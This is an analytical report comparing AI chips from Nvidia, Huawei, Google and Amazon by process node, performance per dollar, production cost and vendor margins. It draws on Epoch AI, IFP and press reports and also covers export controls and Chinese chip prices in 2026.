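Nvidia's recent products allow a rough check, because some generations changed node and one did not. The table shows each chip's peak speed in dense 16-bit arithmetic per computing die, and all the dies are close to the maximum size. The last column shows speed per transistor. The speeds up to the B200 come from Blablová and Rahman, and Rubin's speed and transistor count come from Nvidia.

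| Chip | Node | Dies | Trillion operations per second, per chip | Per die | Billion transistors per die | Trillion operations per second, per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12nm | 1 | 125 | 125 | 21 | 5.9 |
| A100 | 7nm | 1 | 312 | 312 | 54 | 5.8 |
| H100 | 4N | 1 | 989 | 989 | 80 | 12.4 |
| B200 | 4NP | 2 | 2,250 | 1,125 | 104 | 10.8 |
| Rubin | N3P | 2 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 168 | 11.9 |

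The H100 is 3.2 times as fast per die as the A100, which was made on an older node. The B200 uses the same class of node as the H100 and is only 14% faster per die. Its total speed is 2.3 times the H100's mainly because it has a second die.

The transistor counts suggest that the new node accounts for only part of the H100's 3.2-fold gain over the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 has 1.5 times as many transistors, and each transistor does about 2.1 times as much work. Some of this extra work per transistor may also come from the node, because smaller transistors switch faster. Davies and Sankaralingam's factors allow a 1.45-fold increase in speed between 7nm and 5nm. The node therefore accounts for a factor of 1.5 to 2.1, and better design and higher power account for the remaining factor of 1.5 to 2.1.

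The B200 is an imperfect test of what design can do without a new node, because Nvidia was not trying to maximise 16-bit speed per die. It added hardware for 4-bit arithmetic and lowered the power per die from 700 watts to 500. The B200 performs 59% more 16-bit operations per watt than the H100, which performs 81% more than the A100. By this measure, the gain without a major node change was fairly close to the gain with one.

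Rubin's dies are 1.8 times as fast as the B200's in 16-bit arithmetic and have 1.6 times as many transistors, so most of the gain matches the increase in density. Some of the gain comes from a design change rather than the node. Epoch AI notes that Rubin moves the circuits that communicate with the rest of the system onto separate pieces of silicon, which frees space on the computing dies for arithmetic. Nvidia also raised memory speed from 8 to 22 terabytes per second, so the actual move to 3nm should bring a much larger gain than the 1.1 times in the fixed-memory model.

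Huawei's Ascend 910C is a better test of design, because it uses a 7nm-class process like the A100's. It performs 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second on two dies of about 665 mm² each. Per unit of area, that is about 1.5 times the A100's speed, though the 910C came out four years later. The H100 is still about 2.1 times as fast per unit of area as the 910C. Huawei's designers closed part of the gap between the A100 and the H100 without a new node, but more than half of it remained.

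### Gains that do not need a new node

Number formats account for much of the improvement that vendors advertise. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* lists Rubin as 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell for training in 4-bit arithmetic, a gain about twice as large as in 16-bit. Comparisons that switch from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic can make progress look nearly twice as fast as it was, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

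A designer on an older node can also build hardware for lower-precision number formats. The 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the H100 is 2.6 times as fast in that format, compared with 1.3 times in 16-bit. Huawei added 8-bit arithmetic to the Ascend 950, which reaches 1,000 trillion operations per second in that format. This is a third more than the 910C's 16-bit speed, with 40% less silicon. The benefit depends on whether the developer can train a good model with less precise numbers.

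Chipmakers can also put **more silicon in each package** on an older node. Epoch AI reports that Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028, although SMIC's next process will be only a little denser. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more of them. However, a second die roughly doubles the silicon cost, and one faulty connection can ruin a larger and more expensive package. Adding dies therefore raises performance per chip much more than performance per dollar of silicon.

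Stacking dies would fit more transistors into the same footprint. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4nm process this way by 2031, but its first stacked Ascend chip is not due until 2030. Epoch AI expects the result to be less power-efficient, have lower yields and cost more than a true 1.4nm chip.

**The design of the matrix units** depends more on engineering skill than on the node. Nvidia's Tensor Cores, introduced with the V100, multiply small blocks of numbers in a single step. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how later generations handled larger blocks, so each core did more arithmetic per clock cycle. For 16-bit arithmetic, speed per transistor has not risen since the H100. These gains may be running out, or Nvidia may simply have chosen to use its new transistors for shorter formats.

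**Higher power** is the source of performance gains that an older node limits most. Nvidia's B200 uses two and a half times as much power as its A100. Other designers can also raise power, but a 7nm circuit uses about 1.4 times as much power as its 5nm equivalent, so a 7nm chip can do less arithmetic per second before it reaches the limits of its cooling system.

These factors also help explain the 6.75-fold gap in 4-bit speed between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950. About a factor of two comes from the B300's larger area of computing silicon. The B300's transistors are also at least 10% denser than SMIC's process allows, and perhaps 50% denser than Huawei achieves, since real chips usually fall short of a process's maximum density. The remaining factor of two to three comes from matrix-unit design, clock speed and power. A better process would help Huawei with clock speed and power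 but would not give it Nvidia's matrix-unit design.

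## Price records: what buyers got per dollar from newer and older chips

Developers pay the vendor's price, which depends only loosely on what the silicon costs or how much the node contributes to performance. In 2023, a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 bought about 27% more peak arithmetic than a dollar spent on the A100, although the H100 used a newer node and was three times as fast. In early 2025, the Blackwell-generation GB200 offered about 77% more performance per dollar than the H100, although the manufacturing process had barely changed.

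Both ratios come from Epoch AI's estimates of the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 and what buyers paid for them.

### What an average dollar bought

For each quarter, Epoch AI added up the peak performance of the chips sold and divided it by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sold in larger volumes therefore count for more. The estimates cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon.

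Performance here means total processing performance, which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the number format. A chip gets the same score for 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second as for 2,000 trillion 4-bit ones, so halving the bit length raises the score only if it more than doubles the speed.

By this measure, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. But it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100 and H200, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2025 averaged 91% more performance per dollar than chips bought in 2024.

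The 49% annual rate is the slope of a trend line through twelve quarters that include one big product change, so it could easily have been different. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. But Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 offers 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, which also works out to about 49% a year. The fitted rate is therefore probably close to Nvidia's long-run pace.

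The next table gives the performance per dollar of Nvidia's main chips relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. The GB200 and GB300 are versions of the B200 and B300 that Nvidia sells with its own central processor. The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia slowed to comply with US limits on exports to China.

| Chip | Years of sales covered | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2024–2025 | 0.31–0.32 |
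| A100 | 2023 | 0.63–0.65 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | 0.80–0.82 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | 0.89–0.90 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | 0.98–1.00 |
| GB200 | 2024–2025 | 1.72–1.76 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2.30–2.33 |

The H100's performance per dollar improves over time because Epoch AI lists its price as $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Epoch AI uses a single price for each of the other chips. If sellers discounted the A100 once the H100 was available, the H100's real advantage in 2023 was smaller than 27%.

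Export rules can greatly distort price comparisons. Nvidia makes the H20 on the same process as the H100, but the H20 delivers about a third as much peak arithmetic per dollar. Buyers still spent more than $4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025 because Chinese companies could not legally buy anything faster from Nvidia.

Google's and Amazon's in-house chips deliver several times more performance per dollar than the H100, partly because Epoch AI prices them near production cost. They don't explain the overall growth, though, since performance per dollar for the Nvidia chips in the table also improved by about 46% a year between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025.

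### How the GB300's lead depends on number format

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the US think tank IFP, lists the GB300 at 15,000 trillion operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic and 5,000 trillion in 8-bit, the same 8-bit speed as the GB200. Halving the bits therefore triples the GB300's listed speed, rather than doubling it as usual. Epoch AI's score for the GB300 is consistent only with the 4-bit speed.

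For a developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic, the GB300 therefore offers about 1.55 times the H100's performance per dollar, rather than the 2.3 times shown in the table. That is less than the GB200 offers, because the GB300 costs more and is no faster in that format. Counting all GB300s at their 8-bit speed would lower the average performance per dollar for late 2025 by about 18%.

Other estimates of Blackwell's advantage over Hopper agree fairly well when they use the same number format. IFP calculates that the H200 delivers about 70% of the B300's 8-bit performance per dollar, so the B300 delivers about 1.4 times as much as the H200. Del Sozzo and colleagues use total processing performance, as Epoch AI does, and find a 2.57-fold advantage.

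IFP preferred 8-bit arithmetic for training comparisons because, as of December 2025, it knew of no frontier developer that had used Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed to train a large model. Some models used 4-bit numbers for part of the work, but mixed them with longer ones, so the chip still ran at its 8-bit speed. If developers learn to train entirely in 4-bit arithmetic, the disadvantage of staying on Hopper will be closer to the higher estimates.

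### Longer price series

Earlier studies mostly found slower growth. The table converts their results to the same units.

| Study | Period | Chips | Arithmetic | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips sold | 2023–2025 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | Adjusted for bits | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Nvidia data centre GPUs | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
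| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Nvidia data centre GPUs | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, older dataset | 2006–2021 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, older dataset | 2006–2021 | All 470 GPUs | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, older dataset | 2006–2021 | Best value GPU each month | 32-bit | 26% | 3.0 years |

The spread comes partly from the choice of chips. Epoch AI's older dataset combines many kinds of GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and counts each model once, however few people bought it. The 26 models that researchers used for machine learning improved faster than the rest, but that might only be because AI labs were switching to better GPUs over time. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time of those 26 models, 1.5 to 3.1 years, also easily includes the average for all 470 models.

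Estimates also depend on how they treat Nvidia's Tensor Cores. The older dataset's main results use ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves out most of the speed Tensor Cores added from 2017 onwards. Del Sozzo and colleagues count Tensor Core speed as soon as a chip has it. They think this choice and their focus on Nvidia's data centre chips explain why they found 41% growth in 16-bit performance per dollar, while another Epoch AI analysis, of about 170 devices, found 30%.

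But the study's 41% includes a gain that can't be repeated. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the study uses their 32-bit speed for those years, and part of the later growth comes from halving the number of bits. Epoch AI avoids this problem in its series on chips sold by adjusting for the number of bits.

For a developer buying chips to train large models, 40–50% a year is a better guide than the 26–33% from the older dataset's broader groups, because it describes chips the developer would consider. The upper end depends more on how quickly Blackwell replaced Hopper and on 4-bit speeds that few developers could use for training.

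Memory bandwidth per dollar has improved far more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that it grew by only 7.8% a year, doubling about every nine years. A developer whose work depends mainly on memory bandwidth therefore loses much less by keeping an older chip. In IFP's comparison, the H200 and the B300 have similar memory bandwidth per dollar, which fits this pattern.

### One generation in years of progress

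A trend makes it possible to express a price gap as time. If a newer chip offers L times as much performance per dollar and the trend grows by a fraction g each year, the gap is worth

years of trend = ln(L) / ln(1 + g)

For the A100 and the H100 in 2023, L is 1.27. At a growth rate of 49% a year, the gap is ln(1.27) / ln(1.49), or 0.6 years. The last column of the table uses the two ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval for the growth rate.

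| Older and newer chip | Lead per dollar | Years at 49% growth | Years at 66% to 36% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and H100, 2023 | 1.27 | 0.6 | 0.5–0.8 |
| H100 and GB300 in 8-bit, late 2025 | 1.55 | 1.1 | 0.9–1.4 |
| H100 and GB200, early 2025 | 1.77 | 1.4 | 1.1–1.9 |
| H100 and GB300 in 4-bit, late 2025 | 2.33 | 2.1 | 1.7–2.8 |

One chip generation was therefore worth roughly half a year to two years of progress. The gap was smallest between the A100 and the H100, the only pair in the table with a full change of node. The H100 came out two years after the A100, but Epoch AI's figures imply that it cost $30,000 when the A100 cost about $12,000, so the higher price offset most of the gain in speed.

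Progress per dollar comes in jumps, so these gaps don't show how long a developer would have to wait for a given improvement. A developer who put off buying H100s in early 2023 would have found little improvement eight months later, while one who waited from mid-2024 to mid-2025 could have bought twice as much per dollar.

The results also depend heavily on which prices an analyst uses. Blablová and Rahman used release prices where they could find them, and their table gives 13 billion 16-bit operations per second per dollar for the A100, 22 billion for the H100 and 64 billion for the B200. By these figures, the H100 provides 1.7 times as much performance per dollar as the A100, and the B200 provides 2.9 times as much as the H100. At 49% growth a year, those gains would take 1.3 and 2.7 years. Blablová and Rahman priced the H100 at $44,000, and their A100 figure implies a price of about $24,000,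 twice the A100 price implied by Epoch AI's later series.

Neither set of prices is official. Nvidia usually doesn't publish prices for its best data centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped about a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis because they couldn't find reliable prices for them. Epoch AI's later prices are probably closer to what AI companies paid, because they draw on reported transactions and the value of orders.

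### Chips from different nodes on sale together

Comparing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's seems a more direct test of what an older node costs, since Huawei has depended on 7nm-class processes while Nvidia moved to newer ones. Blablová and Rahman found no penalty in speed per dollar for the Ascend 910B, which they date to 2022, the same year as the H100. It had 38% of the H100's 16-bit speed and cost about $16,000, or 36% of the $44,000 they give for the H100.

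That parity disappears at $30,000, the H100 price that Epoch AI later used for 2023. At that price, the H100 performs 33 billion operations per second per dollar, 1.4 times the 910B's 23.5 billion. At the release price of about $34,000 that Epoch AI gives elsewhere, the H100 still performs 1.24 times as many operations per second per dollar as the 910B. Blablová and Rahman also note that the 910B's slower memory and slower links between chips made it less useful for large training runs after 2022.

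Chinese developers could not legally choose between the two chips at these prices, because US rules introduced in October 2022 blocked exports of the H100 to China. Huawei therefore didn't have to match the H100's Western price to sell its chips, and the 910B's price reflects what Chinese buyers would pay more than what the chip cost to make.

IFP estimates that the H200 offers about 16% more processing performance per dollar than the newer Ascend 910C, and 32% more memory bandwidth per dollar. The H200 is about 32% faster, so IFP must have assumed that it costs about 14% more. IFP also incorrectly treats the two chips as equally able to use 8-bit formats. For a developer who trains in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, the H200 offers about 2.3 times as much processing performance per dollar at the same prices.

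The 910C looks much better at later prices. Reuters reported in September 2026 that a 910C board cost more than 110,000 yuan (about $16,400 at the exchange rate Reuters used), up from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year. At $16,400, the 910C performs 46 billion 16-bit operations per second per dollar, compared with 38 billion for an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. The 910C is therefore about 20% ahead in 16-bit arithmetic despite its older manufacturing process, but the H100 is still about 65% ahead if it can use 8-bit arithmetic.

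### Huawei's prices in 2026

Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT now looks much too low. According to Reuters, Huawei was quoting customers more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) by September 2026, up 20–50% in two months. Even the earlier quotes must have been about $25,000–31,000. At the September price, a 950DT costs nearly as much as a B300 but has less than a quarter of its 8-bit speed.

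Huawei also sells a cheaper version, the 950PR, with the same computing dies but slower memory. BNN Bloomberg (2026) put its price at about 50,000 yuan ($6,900) in March. By September it had risen above 80,000 yuan (about $11,900), according to Reuters. The table shows the B300's lead per dollar over each version, with the B300 priced at $40,000 throughout. A figure below 1 means the Huawei chip is ahead.

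| Huawei chip and price | 4-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT at $20,000 (Epoch AI's assumption) | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| 950DT at $25,000–31,000 (mid-2026 quotes) | 4.2–5.2 | 2.8–3.5 | 1.2–1.6 |
| 950DT at $37,255 (September 2026) | 6.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 950PR at $6,900 (March 2026) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 950PR at $11,900 (September 2026) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

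All these leads assume that both chips reach the same fraction of their peak speed. If Huawei's less mature software kept its chips only three-quarters as busy as Nvidia's, every arithmetic figure would be a third higher. The B300's price may also have changed during 2026.

At its March price, the 950PR delivered more 8-bit arithmetic per dollar than the B300, despite its older process. But it isn't a good substitute for the B300 in training, because Huawei designed it for the first stage of answering a query, processing the user's input, which requires relatively little memory bandwidth. Its memory runs at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT and 8 for the B300.

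But comparing the 950DT with the 950PR shows that the older node is not the main reason for the 950DT's high price. SMIC makes the same computing dies for both, yet in September the 950DT cost at least $25,000 more. In the earlier calculation for the 950's two dies, lowering the yield from 90% to 50% added only about $190 to the silicon cost.

Much of the difference comes from memory. US controls have limited China's access to advanced high-bandwidth memory since December 2024, and Reuters's sources said Chinese chipmakers buy it on the grey market at several times the price paid elsewhere. The memory shortage is worldwide, but it affects Chinese designers more because they can't buy openly from the main suppliers.

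Scarcity also raises the price of the cheaper chip. The Information reported that the 950PR's price rose 20% within weeks after Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of units, hoping to run a new DeepSeek model on them. In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu said the company could not make enough Ascend 950 chips to meet demand in China, according to The Indian Express' *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*. Because buyers are competing for too few chips, Huawei can charge well above its costs, so its price increases in 2026 don't mean that the penalty from the older process grew.

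## Company accounts: how vendor margins shift the comparison

Shortages explain part of the price of AI chips in 2026, but Nvidia was charging far more than its production costs long before then. The company keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after paying for production, so customers pay about four times what its products cost to make. A developer that gets chips near cost can therefore use an older process and still pay less than one that buys Nvidia's newest chips. If chips were the only expense, the developer's production costs could be up to four times Nvidia's before it lost that advantage. Servers, networking and power lower that limit to about two times or less.

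### What a B200 costs to make

The best public estimate of what a recent Nvidia chip costs to produce comes from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The last row of the table is the total minus the other components.

| Component | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (192 GB) | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
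| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | about $1,000 | 16% |
| Two computing dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% |

Epoch AI assumes a wafer price of $17,000 and a yield of 40–70%, with 60% most likely. At a 60% yield, a wafer with 60 dies has 36 that work. Each working die then costs $472, so a pair costs about $940.

The losses in packaging are harder to estimate. If a package fails its tests after TSMC has joined the dies and memory, nobody can recover the parts. Epoch AI assumes that 65–95% of packages work, which puts the loss at $420 to $1,700 per good chip.

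The process node directly affects only the cost of the computing dies and their share of the packaging losses, together about 18% of the cost of making the chip. If those costs tripled, the chip would cost about $8,700 to make, or 36% more. The extra $2,300 is less than 7% of a $35,000 selling price.

A designer on an older node can't save much through cheaper silicon. Even free dies would cut the cost of the package by only 18%, while a die one full node behind does perhaps 30–47% less work. The designer therefore needs more packages for the same computation, each with its own memory, packaging and circuit board. These extra parts account for most of the node's effect on production cost.

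Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the share of computing dies stayed at 13–14%. Total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

### From cost to price

At reported prices of $30,000–40,000, a B200 that costs $6,400 to make has a gross margin of 79–84%. Nvidia's actual margin on Blackwell is probably lower, because it sells most of these chips in servers and racks with other components that have lower margins.

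NVIDIA's gross margin for the whole company has stayed within a fairly narrow range. NVIDIA reported 75.5% for the year to January 2025, 71.3% for the following year, and 74.8% for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. The annual figures leave out some accounting items.

A percentage margin also multiplies the cost of parts that Nvidia buys from other companies. Epoch AI estimates that the H200's extra memory costs about $1,000 more than the H100's, which adds about $4,000 to the customer's price at a 75% margin.

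If Nvidia charged the same percentage margin on an old chip and a new one, their prices would have the same ratio as their production costs. Margins hide or reverse a node's effect only when they differ between chips. The largest difference in margin is between chips that developers buy from Nvidia and chips they design themselves.

### The break-even condition

Suppose the newest chip costs c to make and its seller has a gross margin of m. The production cost is then the fraction 1 − m of the price, so the price is c / (1 − m). Another developer gets older-node chips at production cost, but needs k times as much spending on production to get the same computation. The two developers pay the same when

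k × c = c / (1 − m), so k = 1 / (1 − m)

At a 75% margin, k is 4, so a B200 that costs $6,400 to make would sell for $25,600. The other developer could spend the same amount on four chips that each cost $6,400 to make and run a quarter as fast.

This formula favors the older chip too much, because it leaves out the design costs that an in-house developer has to pay. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research and design, were $9.2 billion in the latest quarter, or 8% of revenue. On a $25,600 chip, that is about $2,000. According to 3DTested, Nvidia's chief executive put its spending on modern GPU designs above $10 billion. Spread over the 4.5–5 million Blackwell units that Epoch AI uses in its cost model, that is a similar $2,000–2,200 per chip.

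A developer with lower volumes would spread the design cost over fewer chips. If it spent $10 billion on design and made the equivalent of 500,000 B200s, design would add $20,000 to the cost of each, and most of the saving from avoiding Nvidia's margin would disappear. But a company designing chips for its own models can probably spend much less on design than Nvidia, whose chips have to work for thousands of customers.

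Older chips also need more of everything around them. Four slow chips take up more server slots, network ports and electricity than one fast chip. If these costs are s per chip for both designs, and design costs the in-house developer d for the equivalent of one new chip, the break-even becomes

k = (P − d + s) / (c + s)

where P is the price of the newest chip. This version assumes that one older chip costs as much to make as one new chip, so k is now the number of older chips needed to replace it.

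Epoch AI's price ranges suggest that a GB200 in a complete rack costs about $10,000 more than a B200 on its own. Buildings and electricity add to that, so the table shows the break-even if other costs are $10,000 or $20,000 per chip. Both cases use the B200's $6,400 production cost and $2,000 for design.

| Margin on the newest chip | Simple formula | With design and $10,000 of other costs per chip | With design and $20,000 of other costs per chip |
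|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 71% | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Moving one full node, from 7nm to 5nm, makes a die roughly 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. A developer one node behind that gets its chips at production cost, without Nvidia's margin, would therefore be about level with Nvidia's customers, and possibly somewhat ahead. Moving from 7nm to 3nm could make a die 2.6 times as fast, and avoiding the margin would not make up for a gap that large.

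### Google's and Amazon's chips

Google and Amazon come closest to the at-cost buyer in the formula. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.88 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, Amazon's Trainium2 4.38 times as much, and Nvidia's GB300 2.33 times as much. The GB300's figure is based on its 4-bit speed and falls to about 1.55 in 8-bit arithmetic, which widens the in-house chips' lead.

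All four chips belong to TSMC's 5nm family, so comparing them shows the effect of margins more than the effect of nodes. The next table separates production cost from price. The H100's production cost is a Raymond James analyst's estimate, reported by 3DTested. The same analyst estimated the B200's production cost at about $6,000, close to Epoch AI's figure. The TPU costs and Trainium2's price come from Epoch AI's chip sales data. Speeds are for 8-bit arithmetic, and the TPU v7's speed is based on Patel and colleagues' estimate that the chip is about 10% slower than a GB200.

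| Chip | Speed (H100 = 1) | Production cost | Price to main buyer | Speed per production dollar (H100 = 1) | Speed per purchase dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | $3,100 | $26,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B200 | 2.3 | $6,400 | $35,000 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| TPU v6e | 0.9 | $1,750 | $4,100 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| TPU v7 | 2.3 | $5,050 | $12,000 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Trainium2 | 0.7 | no estimate | $4,000 | no estimate | 4.4 |

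The TPU v6e provides 1.6 times as much arithmetic as the H100 per dollar of production cost and 5.9 times as much per dollar of purchase price. The remaining factor of 3.6 comes from the difference in markups. Some of the v6e's production advantage comes from having less memory, with two stacks to the H100's five. Patel and colleagues say this made the v6e painful for beginners to use, although developers who split their models across chips well could get very cheap arithmetic.

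Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which handles the physical design and the orders to TSMC. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at 50–65%, so a TPU v7 that costs about $5,000 to make costs Google about $12,000. Amazon's outside design partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Trainium. But Amazon does more of the design itself, through its chip-design subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, and the $4,000 price of a Trainium2 excludes that spending.

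In-house chips also require more work on software. According to Patel and colleagues, Google keeps its best tools for TPUs internal, so outside customers get weaker performance unless they have strong engineers. The lower price can offset much weaker performance. They estimate that a TPU v7 costs Google no more per useful operation than a GB300, even if the TPU reaches only 15% of its peak speed while the GB300 reaches 30%.

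Google's advantage shrinks when the rest of the system is included, as the corrected formula predicts. On chip prices alone, a TPU v7 gives Google about 2.8 times as much peak speed per dollar as a GB200 at around $37,000. Patel and colleagues estimate that the TPU's total cost of ownership, which includes the server, network and running costs, is about 44% lower than the GB200's. After adjusting for the TPU's lower speed, that gives Google about 1.6 times as much peak speed per dollar.

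Comparing Nvidia's Rubin with Trainium2 does test the effect of the node, because Rubin uses TSMC's 3nm process and Trainium2 uses 5nm. Rubin is six times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so it would have to cost less than $24,000 to be cheaper than Trainium2 for the same amount of computing. In 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin is about 13 times as fast if Trainium2 runs twice as fast as it does in 16-bit, which raises the threshold to about $52,000. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at $38,000–49,000, so Rubin almost certainly costs more than $24,000 and may cost close to $52,000. Trainium2 would then be cheaper for developers who train in 16-bit arithmetic, and the two chips would cost about the same for those who train in 8-bit. But thirteen Trainium2 chips also need far more server and network equipment than one Rubin.

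### What outside customers pay for TPUs

Google used to keep TPUs for its own work and for cloud customers. It now also sells them as hardware, which gives some idea of their market value.

The largest known deal is with the AI company Anthropic, for a million TPU v7 chips. Patel and colleagues report that Broadcom will sell Anthropic 400,000 of them in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. That is twice what Google pays for the chip alone, but it also covers the other equipment in the rack. According to Epoch AI, Patel and colleagues estimate that a GB200 in a rack costs $44,000–49,000. At those prices, Anthropic gets about 1.6 to 1.8 times as much peak speed per dollar from the TPUs.

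Anthropic will rent the other 600,000 chips from Google at an estimated $1.60 an hour each. The contract is worth about $42 billion, or $70,000 per chip, which would cover five years of continuous use. Patel and colleagues think a customer like Anthropic pays up to 30% less per hour than a GB200 would cost, so it gets at most about 1.3 times the GB200's peak speed per dollar. Google's margin removes roughly half of the 60% advantage that Google itself has. Anthropic is a favoured customer, so others probably pay more.

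Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not publish its revenue or margin from hardware sales, according to Reuters' *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow*. One investor told Reuters that he saw no reason for the margin to differ much from Nvidia's. Morgan Stanley analysts assume a 30% margin, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*.

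Morgan Stanley's figure of 30% seems more plausible. With a 75% margin on top of the $12,000 it pays Broadcom, Google would charge $48,000 for a TPU v7. That is more than a GB200 costs, and the TPU is slightly slower and harder to use. At 30%, the price would be about $17,000, of which Broadcom and Google would together keep about 70%. An outside buyer would then pay about 3.4 times what the chip costs to make, compared with about 5.5 times for a B200 at $35,000. The TPU is only about a fifth cheaper to make, so most of the buyer's saving would come from the lower markup.

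Buyers and lenders also have to consider what the equipment would be worth to someone else. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA said TPUs are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. In a $63 billion leasing deal for Anthropic, Broadcom agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses, up to about $43 billion, if Anthropic stops paying. The chip's price does not include the cost of that guarantee.

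### Why Chinese developers mostly miss out

Huawei can use its own Ascend chips at production cost, but companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance have to buy them at the market price. There is no reliable public figure for Huawei's margin, and memory prices make it hard to estimate.

If the silicon for the Ascend 950DT's two computing dies costs $430, as estimated above, and the rest of the chip costs the same as in a B200, the 950DT would cost about $5,800 to make. At the September 2026 price of $37,255, Huawei's margin would be 84%, similar to Nvidia's on a B200. If Huawei paid five times as much for memory, the chip would cost about $20,500 to make and the margin would be 45%.

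Whether Huawei benefits from getting its chips at cost also depends on the uncertain price of memory. It needs about 4.5 of these chips to match the 8-bit speed of one B300, which costs about $40,000. If memory is cheap, those chips would cost Huawei $26,000 to make, which is less than the B300 before counting design, servers and power. If memory is expensive, they would cost $92,000. The price of silicon from SMIC barely affects either result.

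Subsidies for SMIC can do little to lower the price of an Ascend chip, because even free wafers would save Huawei only about 1% of the 950DT's September price. Subsidies could matter much more if they paid for new factories, especially for memory, because more supply would reduce the premium that buyers pay for scarce chips. Subsidizing buyers would help less while supply is fixed, because they would have more money to bid for the same number of chips and Huawei could raise its prices.

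Nvidia's H20 was expensive for a different reason. Nvidia had deliberately reduced its speed, so buyers got less performance for their money. The chip sold for $10,000–15,000. If it cost as much to make as an H100, Nvidia's margin was about 74% at a price of $12,000, compared with 88% for an H100 at $26,000 on the same cost estimate. Epoch AI's price range for the H20 also fell slightly between 2024 and 2025, whereas a growing scarcity premium would have raised it.

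Scarcity is easier to see in the price of the Siyuan 590, which SMIC makes for the Chinese chip designer Cambricon on a 7nm-class process. Its average price rose 26% between 2024 and 2025, to 58,760 yuan (about $8,510), as the US government banned H20 exports. Epoch AI suggests another possible reason for the increase. ByteDance provided about 79% of Cambricon's revenue in 2024 and may have negotiated a large discount, which would have had less effect on the average price by 2025, when four new large buyers had joined ByteDance among Cambricon's top five customers.

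Even after that increase, the Siyuan 590 offered about 80% as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as a $26,000 H100, and about 2.5 times as much as an H20. Cambricon could raise its price because its customers could not legally buy the H100.

### What would happen if Nvidia cut its prices

Nvidia's production costs and operating expenses together were about a third of its revenue in the latest quarter, so in principle it could cut its prices by two-thirds and still cover them. A rival on an older node is competitive partly because Nvidia does not do this. If Nvidia's margin dropped from 75% to 50%, the break-even in the simple formula would fall from 4 to 2. With design and other costs included, it would fall to 1.2–1.3, and a developer one node behind could no longer match Nvidia's customers.

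Developers who buy Nvidia's chips at full price would gain most if Nvidia cut its prices. Google's own costs would stay the same, but its advantage over these developers would shrink, and it would probably have to charge less for the TPUs it sells. Chinese developers who cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips would fall further behind their foreign competitors. At September 2026 prices, Nvidia's B300 offers 4.2 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as the Chinese 950DT. A 30% cut in the B300's price would raise that to 6, even with no change to the 950DT.

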